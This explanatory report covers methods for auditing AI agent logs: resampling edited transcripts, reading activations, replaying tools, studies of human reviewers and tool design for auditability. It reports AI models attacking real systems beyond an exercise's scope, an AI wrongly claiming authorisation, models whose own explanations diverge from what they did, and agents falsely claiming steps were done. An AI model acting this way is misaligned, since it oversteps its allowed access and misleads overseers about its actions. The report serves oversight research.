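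An auditor's question can also prompt the thought the auditor is looking for. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it recognised as real. Asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model answered every time that the authorisation did not. The model could work out the right answer when prompted, but in reruns of key moments its reasoning raised the issue only 1.5% of the time.

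The boiler firm's auditor would have the same difficulty. If the auditor asked "Did you realise that Mr Hale works for another company?", the agent would probably say yes, because the fact is in its context and the question mentions it. That answer would not show whether the fact influenced the agent when it wrote the email.

### Rerunning the model from an edited transcript

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a trajectory, often with edits, to see whether its action changes. It tests the model's behavior, so it doesn't depend on the model's own explanation.

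Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, just before it committed to its plan. Anthropic edited the preceding tool output to make the environment look more real or more simulated, then let the model continue for five turns.

At action 67, the evidence of a real system raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At action 58, the model acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of reruns, and the edits had no clear effect. The evidence therefore changed what the model said much more than what it did, which is hard to reconcile with the July account.

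The model's view of its environment still mattered. In reruns where Anthropic added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

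| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's tendency to continue its recent activity outweighed the instruction within a few turns. So an auditor who finds an instruction in a log can't assume it still had much influence several steps later. The agent had the same tools in every row of the table, so this effect comes from the length and order of the run, not from the action space.

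Resampling can also distinguish runs that look alike. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had mistakenly assumed it had permission, so clearer rules about scope might have stopped it.

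An auditor who has only one log may overestimate how careful a model is. In a third incident, an internal research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns.

### What an edit can and cannot show

The main weakness of resampling is that an edit may change the model's behavior regardless of what it says. When Anthropic began the internal model's reasoning with a sentence saying that the environment was real, the model stopped in every rerun. A neutral sentence in the same place also appeared to raise the rate of stopping, from 5.5% to 14%. An auditor should therefore compare an edited run with both the original and a run that has a similar but irrelevant edit.

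Unnatural edits can have too little effect. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts changed the outcome little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model generated itself at the insertion point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

Anthropic's edits might have had little effect on Mythos 5's actions for the same reason. This is less likely because the model's statements changed a lot, so it evidently processed the new evidence.

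Deleting an input may not remove its influence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint but kept part of the reasoning. The model still chose the hinted answer more often than it normally would, and the effect grew as it received more of the old reasoning.

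In the boiler firm's test, if the auditor deletes the guidance page but keeps the reasoning the agent wrote at steps 3 and 4, that reasoning may still reflect the page's advice. To remove all of the page's influence, the auditor would have to rerun everything after step 2, including the tool calls.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies this kind of test to tool choices by comparing how often an agent picks a tool with and without an irrelevant cue in the request. An agent can make an unnecessary web search because of such a cue, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so an auditor who checked only the answer would find nothing odd.

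*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) adds decoy tools to an agent's tool set, each with one flaw, such as a name that doesn't match what the tool does. If the agent picks the misnamed decoy, it probably chose by name without using the description. This gives an auditor a more specific explanation than "wrong tool", but each tool property needs a separate decoy.

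### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Anthropic has a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions. It has another that measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the descriptions of its activations contained a signal that the environment was real, although there was none in the nearby text. The second tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was calling the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%).

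Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. The tool that writes the descriptions can make things up. It sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing while the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the description may only have summarised that text.

A model's activations can also contain information that doesn't control what the model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that moves left, right, up or down through a grid. They could read facts about the grid from its activations, but changing the activations had only a limited effect on its moves. When they gave it reasoning text from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow that text.

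The written reasoning therefore affected the action, but the model usually announced its choice after settling on it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at points throughout its reasoning and made it choose a move. The move it chose typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where they could identify a sentence announcing the choice, the model's preference had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. An auditor who looks for the moment of decision in the text may instead find a report of a choice the model had already made.

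Research on tool calls is at an earlier stage. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a pattern in a model's activations that affects whether it calls a tool at all, and finds it across different tools and subjects. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from activations whether a tool is needed and how risky the next call is. They note that they tested which activations their classifiers rely on, but did not test which ones cause the model to call a tool. Neither study explains why an agent with a hundred tools would pick one over another.

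Most companies could not use these methods anyway, because a firm that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to its activations. The boiler firm would have to ask the model's developer.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about resampling and activations. For an auditor who wants to know what caused an action, resampling seems more valuable than this ranking suggests. Anthropic's July account went wrong because it relied on the models' own statements, and resampling produced some of the clearest evidence against that account.

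### Replaying an agent that uses tools

Rerunning only the agent's next step is fairly simple, since the auditor needs just the model and the prompt. To see what would have happened afterwards, the auditor also needs results for any tool calls that the agent didn't make in the original run.

Suppose the auditor reruns the office agent from step 3 without the guidance page, and the agent searches the mailbox for the tenant's name. The log doesn't contain the result of that search. The auditor could run the real tool, but the mailbox now contains Mr Hale's complaint. The courier's service would now report that the boiler has arrived. If the agent reached step 7, it might email Mr Hale again.

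Anthropic's solution was to have a Claude model invent the tool outputs. Anthropic acknowledges that these outputs can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, so the agent may behave differently. Each new tool gives the simulator another kind of result to imitate. Simulating a courier only requires a plausible delivery time, but simulating a shell requires keeping track of every file and program the agent might touch.

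Replay works best when the whole environment is a program that researchers control. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents use 15 tools to issue refunds, adjust stock and send emails. The same call in the same situation always gives the same result. To test a correction, the researchers restore the exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the agent continue. They do this five times, then five times with the original action as a placebo.

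A placebo, in which the agent is rerun with nothing changed, is essential because agents often recover by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs from random steps without changing anything, 28% of the continuations succeeded. An auditor who changed a step and saw the same success rate might wrongly conclude that the change had helped. The best of 13 models proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, but five of the failed runs still failed with every model's correction.

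Canale and Soulis also scored the models' diagnoses in two ways, by how often a model chose the same step as the other models and by how well it repaired the run. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.43, and a model could do well on the first but be mediocre on the second. Agreement among reviewers about the faulty step is therefore weak evidence that changing that step would have prevented the failure.

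Few real agents work in such a controlled environment. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the successive states of software projects from coding agents' logs. Its method needs a separate program to interpret each family of editing tools, and it does not execute arbitrary shell or Python commands, so it can miss changes that those commands made. Supporting each additional narrow tool takes more work, but a general-purpose tool can make exact replay impractical.

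*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations instead. Shah also points out that models hosted by a provider may give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Reruns therefore give a range of outcomes.

Auditors who compare steps by rerunning them can mistake an irrelevant early step for one that mattered, because rerunning it also reruns everything after it and gives the agent another chance to avoid a later mistake. Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome. This method found the right step in a made-up three-step example, but Shah did not test it on real incidents.

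A failure may also need two causes together. Suppose the office agent mentions the hospital only if it has read both the medical note and the guidance page. Removing either one prevents the sentence, so an auditor who tests them one at a time would assign full blame to each. To find every such combination among *s* data sources, the auditor would have to test 2*ˢ* sets of sources, which is 16 sets for four sources and about a trillion for 40. Shah avoids testing every set by testing random combinations and dividing responsibility between steps according to their average effects.

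### What reruns cost

An auditor who tries *k* edits at each of *T* steps and draws *n* samples per edit needs *T* × *k* × *n* reruns. The *k* edits include an unedited version, which serves as the placebo.

Each rerun may also have to continue to the end, because changing one step means executing all the later ones again (*CausalFlow*, 2026). If reruns end at the same step as the original, the agent takes *k* × *n* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2 steps in total. The table shows both numbers for 20 samples per edit.

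| Steps in the run (*T*) | Edits per step (*k*) | Reruns | Steps the agent takes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 640 | 2,880 |
| 8 | 40 | 6,400 | 28,800 |
| 80 | 4 | 6,400 | 259,200 |
| 1,881 | 4 | 150,480 | 142 million |

Testing ten times as many edits takes ten times as much computation, but having ten times as many steps takes 90 times as much here, because there are more places to start from and each rerun is longer. Anthropic's incident runs took between 10 and 34 hours each. Even at 10 hours, the reruns in the last row would take about 86 years on one machine.

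A larger action space mainly increases the number of edits an auditor has to test. To find out whether any other tool would have led to a better result at a given step, an auditor must test 5 alternatives if the agent has 6 tools, and 99 if it has 100. More data sources also mean more inputs to remove. Neither Anthropic nor Canale and Soulis varied the number of tools, so how much work this adds in practice is unknown.

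Auditors can't use far fewer samples without losing precision. If an agent takes an action about half the time, 20 samples give a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points, and 100 samples reduce it to about 10. Rare behaviour takes more samples to detect. Anthropic's internal model stopped only 5.5% of the time, so with only 20 reruns, Anthropic would have had about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it stop.

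In practice, auditors can test only a few steps and explanations. They will usually choose these by reading the agent's reasoning, so if that reasoning is misleading, they may also miss the right experiment. Even a developer with full access to its model has to be selective. AISI found that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of those transcripts in depth and covers the other eight together.

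The office run takes much less work to investigate, because Mr Hale complained about a specific sentence, which first appears at step 5. The auditor could rerun that step 20 times with each of the four sources removed in turn and 20 times with nothing removed, for a total of 100 short reruns. None would need a simulated tool, because the auditor could see from the draft whether the agent had mentioned the hospital.

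## What human reviewers catch and what their time costs

Most of the searches, graphs and reruns described so far end with a person reading part of a log and deciding what it means. The few experiments on how well people do this suggest that reviewers often miss errors but still feel sure of their verdicts.

### Small errors in a long list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies run at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

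In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work with the standard display, which lists every step alongside summaries and screenshots. They could also correct the agent while it ran, so the study partly tested live supervision. Many of the finished tasks were still wrong: 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

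In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. Rereading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, because the evidence was in the cart.

The aquarium errors were mostly unstated assumptions. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

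Nine of the 12 participants complained that the display was too long, repetitive or hard to follow.

### Three shorter displays

In the second study, participants reviewed finished runs and judged whether the agent's answers were correct, which is closer to an after-the-fact audit. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants could also open the full log.

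| Display | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked explanation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows a sensible plan clearly but doesn't show mistakes within a step. The office run would look fine as a flowchart, because the steps would be that the agent looked up the tenant, read the guidance, checked the delivery time and wrote to Mr Hale.

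Participants who used the checklist still opened the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the linked explanation.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per run.

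| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 41 seconds less on average with the new display, and the standard deviation of their times was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives 0.66, which a small-sample correction reduces to about 0.65. The minus sign means the new display took less time. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

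These estimates are imprecise because the study was small. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made participants noticeably less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole rise in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the old display.

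Participants' confidence also became less informative. With the old display, participants who accepted an answer gave an average confidence of 5.1 when they were right and 3.6 when they were wrong. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so a manager could no longer have used reviewers' confidence to decide which accepted answers to recheck.

The researchers suspect that the checklist's ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had based the ticks on the agent's own log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A checklist for the office run would probably have ticks for the right recipient and delivery time. It would cover the tenant's privacy only if someone had thought to make that a requirement.

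### Confident reviewers of a coding agent

A larger experiment found similar overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

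Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 (79%) of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required ones | 65 |
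| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways. The largest drop came when they had to decide what to check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero, but the reviewer has to think of refunds first. Similarly, a reviewer of the office run has to think to check whether the email includes too much information.

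Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time also includes fixing the code, so the difference does not prove that slower reviewers find more.

In the second half of the experiment, after seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first half. They made extra checks about as often as before, but were better at recognising what those checks showed. This suggests that companies could train reviewers by showing them what they missed.

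Vigilance may fade quickly, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task where the code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds for auditors, it is a serious problem, because most of the runs they read will be harmless.

The participants were supervising an agent and could edit its code, whereas an auditor reads a stored log. The overall success rate also depends on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

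### Whether reviewers need to know each tool

In the same experiment, people who knew more Python fixed more defects. The 6 beginners fixed 17% of them, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the 7 advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small and participants rated their own skill, but the result suggests that it is more important for a reviewer to understand the work than to understand the agent.

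For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers found code they had not written harder to review. One spent a long time understanding an agent's code just to change something like a font size. After asking an agent to fix a mistake, developers also felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

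Many of them therefore took shortcuts, with some trusting the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done and some treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The experiments show that both shortcuts can miss errors. Participants in the Microsoft studies accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and every silent defect in the Python tasks passed the supplied checks.

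Reviewers who do not know how people normally do a job will miss some mistakes. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that answer questions about industrial equipment such as chillers. A common error was to skip a required step or falsely claim to have completed it. A reviewer has to know the required procedure to recognise that a step was skipped.

Reviewers' expertise therefore probably limits review as agents gain tools. The six tools in the office run are easy to understand, but someone who knows the mailbox may not know the rules on medical data. If the agent used a shell, the reviewer might have to read a database query, a Python script and a mail command, all from that one tool. But the direct evidence covers only one programming language and 36 people.

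### How long a review takes

Published review times range from about four minutes to two hours per run, partly because reviewers had different jobs.

Badave and colleagues had people read each industrial run step by step. These reviewers recorded whether an agent had invented something or departed from the evidence, what kind of error it was, where it began and why they thought so. They then compared their verdict with a language model's.

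In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists reviewed errors that a language model had already flagged. They judged whether each flag was correct, in the right place but poorly explained, or a false alarm. They could see the whole run but did not have to look for errors the model had missed, so a complete audit would probably take longer.

| Runs | Reviewers' job | Time per run | Time for 10,000 runs |
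|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Decide whether the answer is correct | About 4 minutes | About 650 hours |
| Industrial equipment (Badave and colleagues) | Find, classify and explain errors | 8 to 12 minutes | 1,300 to 2,000 hours |
| Customer service, τ-bench (Pisupati and colleagues) | Judge errors a model flagged | About 20 minutes | About 3,300 hours |
| Data analysis, DA-Code (Pisupati and colleagues) | Judge errors a model flagged | About 30 minutes | 5,000 hours |

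Reviewing 10,000 runs at 20 minutes each would take two full-time reviewers about a year. Even at 10 minutes each, the boiler firm's 100,000 runs a year would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time reviewers. A company with as many transcripts as the 481 million Anthropic searched could not have people read them all.

Reviewing an agent's run can take longer than doing the task. Pisupati and colleagues cite an estimate that annotating a run on SWE-bench takes about two hours. An experienced engineer should need about one hour to solve each of the benchmark's software problems.

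In the *Counsel* data, review took 20 minutes for customer-service agents and 30 for data-analysis agents, and the difference may be related to their tools. The customer-service agents had specific tools for their job, while the data-analysis agents wrote Python, database queries and shell commands. *Counsel* attributes the extra time to the complexity of judging code. This is consistent with general-purpose tools making review slower, but the two sets also contain different tasks, and the runs may differ in length.

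### How companies use human review

Companies have so far kept review manageable partly by keeping runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems whose run length was reported, 68% took fewer than 10 steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 whose evaluation method was reported, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, and 52% used a language model as a judge.

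The survey dates from 2025, and agents can now work for much longer without help, so the share of short runs may have fallen. Respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and agent-building events. Developers the researchers interviewed said they deliberately limited what their agents could do to keep them reliable. If a company removes such limits, its reviewers have longer runs to read and more kinds of action to understand.

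All the interviewed teams that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review. The model gives each response a confidence score, and experts check the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample can catch cases where the model is confident but wrong.

Reading a random sample of runs will seldom turn up rare mistakes. In the earlier example, 10 of the office agent's 100,000 runs disclosed medical details. Reading a random 2% of the runs at 10 minutes each would take about 330 hours, with only about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one disclosure. The two rounds of automatic screening would leave employees about 18 runs to read, which would take about three hours and include 8 of the 10 disclosures.

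### Dividing the work

Automated reviewers are better at some errors than others. In the industrial runs, a language model and a human reviewer agreed on whether a run contained an invented or unsupported step in 176 of 224 cases. In the 141 runs where both found a problem, Badave and colleagues compared what kinds of error they had identified:

| Error the human reviewer identified | Also identified by the model |
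|---|---|
| Skipped a required step or claimed to have done it | 78 of 91 |
| Stated something the data contradicted | 50 of 62 |
| Acted outside its role | 32 of 46 |
| Drew a conclusion that did not follow | 4 of 19 |
| Referred to something that did not exist in the run | 3 of 13 |

This suggests using a model for a first pass and having people concentrate on faulty reasoning and references to things that never happened. But the model's instructions had no separate place for the tools' results, so the model may have lacked the evidence needed to catch some of these errors. The human labels may also be unreliable, since only one person reviewed each run. Each reviewer's file contained the model's verdict, which they were told to ignore at first.

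Even when a model finds an error, its explanation may be wrong. In the *Counsel* data, people agreed with the best model about the location of 88% of the errors it flagged, but accepted its reasoning for only 65%. A reviewer can use the flag to decide where to look, but should work out independently what went wrong. These figures don't show how many errors the model missed.

Ordinary programs can also find what other reviewers overlook. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the text of the failed runs in Who&When, the set of multi-agent runs described earlier. In 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators had no category for this and mostly blamed other agents.

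The team also had a language model examine 95 failed runs. It judged that 72% of them contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. If the model was right, an automated reviewer could help by looking for contradictions that the agents ignored. The study left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because they were too long to read in one pass, so the longest runs may need a different approach.

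A more basic objection is that an automated reviewer's report is itself the output of a language model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that trade in financial markets, compares such a report to a "management representation", an auditor's term for a statement from the people under audit that the auditor still has to check. The survey argues that a model auditing another model only adds one more unverified account unless its conclusions rest on records that neither model can change.

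One proposal divides the work among ordinary software, a language model and a person. The software keeps the records, replays decisions and compares the agent's account with outside sources. The language model, which has read-only access, sorts the cases and drafts findings, citing a record for each finding. The person then checks the cited records and signs off. The model should come from a different family than the agent it audits, since two copies of one model may share blind spots.

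In their invented example, a trading agent's books show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The pizza order had the same kind of mismatch, between the log and the cart, and a program that compared the two would have caught it without a human reader. For the office run, software could compare the logged email with the copy on the mail server and list every record the agent had opened. The model could flag a sentence in the email as coming from a medical note, and an employee could read the email and the note.

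Nobody has tested this arrangement as a whole, and the human check may be its weakest part. Ren and colleagues warn that people tend to defer to automated findings, so they want reviewers to read the cited records instead of the model's summary. Links to the evidence may not be enough, because participants in the Microsoft studies had them in the new display and still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. A company could measure the problem by adding a few runs with known faults to its reviewers' queue and counting how many they approve.

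## Designing the tool set so that its use can be audited

The boiler firm could also make audits easier by changing the agent's tools before the agent runs. It could replace the six narrow tools with a shell, offer fewer tools for each request, or limit which systems the agent can reach. Each choice changes what an auditor finds in the log, and some make the agent worse at its job.

### Two actions recorded two ways

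Suppose the office agent saves its draft as a file, emails the text to Mr Hale and then deletes the file. The table shows hypothetical log entries for the email and the deletion.

| Action | Entry with narrow tools | Entry with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Send the email | `send_email`; recipient: Mr Hale's address; body: the full text; result: accepted | `shell`; command: `python3 notify.py contact.txt hale.txt`; exit code 0 |
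| Delete the file | `delete_file`; path: `/drafts/hale.txt`; result: deleted | `shell`; command: `rm -f "$D"/hale*`; exit code 0 |

A program can check the narrow entries directly. If the firm allows deletions only in the drafts folder, the program compares one path with the rule.

The shell entries take more work to audit. To know what the email said and who received it, an auditor needs the script and both text files as they were when the command ran. The deletion command identifies the folder only by the variable D, which the agent set earlier. The asterisk makes the command delete every file whose name starts with "hale", and the log doesn't show how many there were. An exit code of 0 doesn't show that any files were deleted, because with the `-f` option the command also returns 0 when there is nothing to delete.

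The agent could have typed `rm /drafts/hale.txt`, which would have left a log entry about as clear as the narrow one. But a program that checks for deletions can't search only for `rm`, because the agent could also delete a file with a Python script or by moving another file over it. *CARE* (2026) presents a checker that examines shell commands before they run. It converts each command to a standard form, settles the clear cases with fixed rules and sends the rest to a language model. An auditor could apply the same method to old logs, though the unclear commands would still require judgement.

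Narrow tools create extra work, because the auditor has to learn each tool's definition and developers have to log each tool properly. A shell, by contrast, has one log format, and many engineers already know its commands.

### Turning tool definitions into rules

Some measured evidence suggests that checkable rules help auditors. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) generates rules from tool definitions, any written policy and the earlier steps of a run. A program or a language model checks each step against the rules, and another model uses the list of violations to find the critical step. In one run, a shopping agent said that 11 T-shirt options were available. A check based on one rule recounted the options in the tool's result and found that the number was wrong.

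On failed runs that people had labelled, this method was on average 75% better than earlier methods at locating the critical step. This result supports using rules, but it isn't specific evidence for narrow tools, because Barke and colleagues did not compare the same agents with and without a shell.

The simplest rules would also have caught very little. A malformed tool call was the critical failure in only 1 of the 170 runs, while the agent had misread a tool's output in about 30%. So the most useful rules are probably those that compare what the agent claimed with what the tool returned.

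### When the logged command is not the one that ran

A command can change on its way from the agent to the program that executes it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how `console.log("test")` can lose its quotation marks, which makes it a different instruction. The researchers took 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on Windows and passed them through the same software again, without executing them. About 2.5% of the calls changed. Among the riskiest calls through Claude Code's Bash tool, such as very long ones and those with double backslashes, 12% changed.

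An auditor who reads only the log is likely to blame the agent for failures it did not cause. Two people classified a sample of 102 failed commands and attributed 56 of the failures to changes made after the agent sent the command. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, read the logs and blamed the agent for 97. Yang and colleagues compared the sent and received commands and correctly identified 54 of the 56, wrongly flagging one other. Qwen2.5-72B is an old model, so a newer one might read the logs more accurately.

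Whether a command arrives intact depends on the software around the shell. On Linux, all 4,012 commands from nine developers did. Typed tools can also have this problem. When one file tool on Windows received the file name `a:b`, it wrote the text to a hidden part of a file called `a` and reported success. For either kind of tool, the best record would include both what the agent sent and what the receiving program got.

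### What each interface costs the agent

A company that chooses an agent's tools to make auditing easier needs to know how the choice affects the agent. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 500 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model had either a shell alone or a predefined set of eight tools, which included the shell and tools for reading, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages.

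| Model and tasks | Success, predefined tools | Success, shell only | Cost per task, predefined tools | Cost per task, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B, software | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B, software | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B, software | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, software | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |
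| Nemotron-3 30B, command line | 13.5% | 3.4% | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B, command line | 28.1% | 23.6% | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B, command line | 44.9% | 50.6% | $2.43 | $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, command line | 37.1% | 43.8% | $2.22 | $2.75 |

The smallest model did badly with only a shell, partly because it kept calling tools it didn't have. The largest Nemotron model solved more tasks with the shell, at a lower cost. Each model tried each task once per set-up. Only four of the eight differences in success were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the shell.

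Fan and colleagues warn that their comparison does not isolate the number of tools or the amount of work each action does. The models with predefined tools received different instructions. The software also tracked the files they had read and changed with those tools, and automatically checked their edits for errors. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

In the study, the largest Nemotron model made 67 calls per software problem when it had only a shell, instead of 98, and the median size of its largest edit grew from 18 lines to 54. An auditor would have fewer entries to read, but each would contain more. The study did not measure how quickly or accurately anyone could review the runs.

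Adding narrow tools may not help an auditor much if the agent can still use a shell. On the command-line tasks, Mistral's model had all eight tools but used the shell for 72% of its actions.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform without a shell, using two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On tasks in a simulated software company, the models scored 67% to 69% with only a shell and about 45% with 60 typed tools. On banking, consulting and corporate law tasks, they scored 45% to 49% with the shell and 40% to 41% with 20 typed tools. They also used fewer tokens with the shell in every case.

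Part of the gap may exist because the 60 typed tools did not cover everything the shell could reach. The choice of interface mattered least in corporate law, so a company whose agent does a narrow job might lose little by removing the shell.

Call counts would mislead an auditor here, because the shell agents made slightly fewer calls than the typed-tool agents on the company tasks, but a typical shell call contained four commands. Some typed tools are also broad. The `mail` tool in the professional tasks takes the action as an argument, so its name alone doesn't show whether the agent read or sent a message.

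Mak and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the model writes programs that can act only by calling the typed tools. The agent can still combine several steps, and if the company logs each call, an auditor gets named actions with typed arguments. This used fewer tokens than calling the tools one at a time, but the scores were mostly similar and were well below those with a shell. They recommend it where security rules require a fixed list of tools, but they did not test whether it makes review easier.

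### Offering only the tools a task needs

A company can keep a large catalogue of tools but give the agent only those it needs for each request. If an employee asks the office agent when a boiler will arrive, the agent needs the record search and the courier query but not the sending tool. An auditor could then rule out that the agent had sent an email without reading the run, as long as no other available tool could send one. The log would have to record which tools the agent had at each step.

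*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) recommends treating every visible tool as authority the agent already holds, and adding risky tools only when a step needs them and the agent has permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to arguments, returned data and helper agents. Limiting the returned data would have protected the tenant, because the agent could not have disclosed the note about the hospital if the record search had returned her order number without it.

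These are arguments about security, and no published experiment appears to have measured the benefit for auditors.

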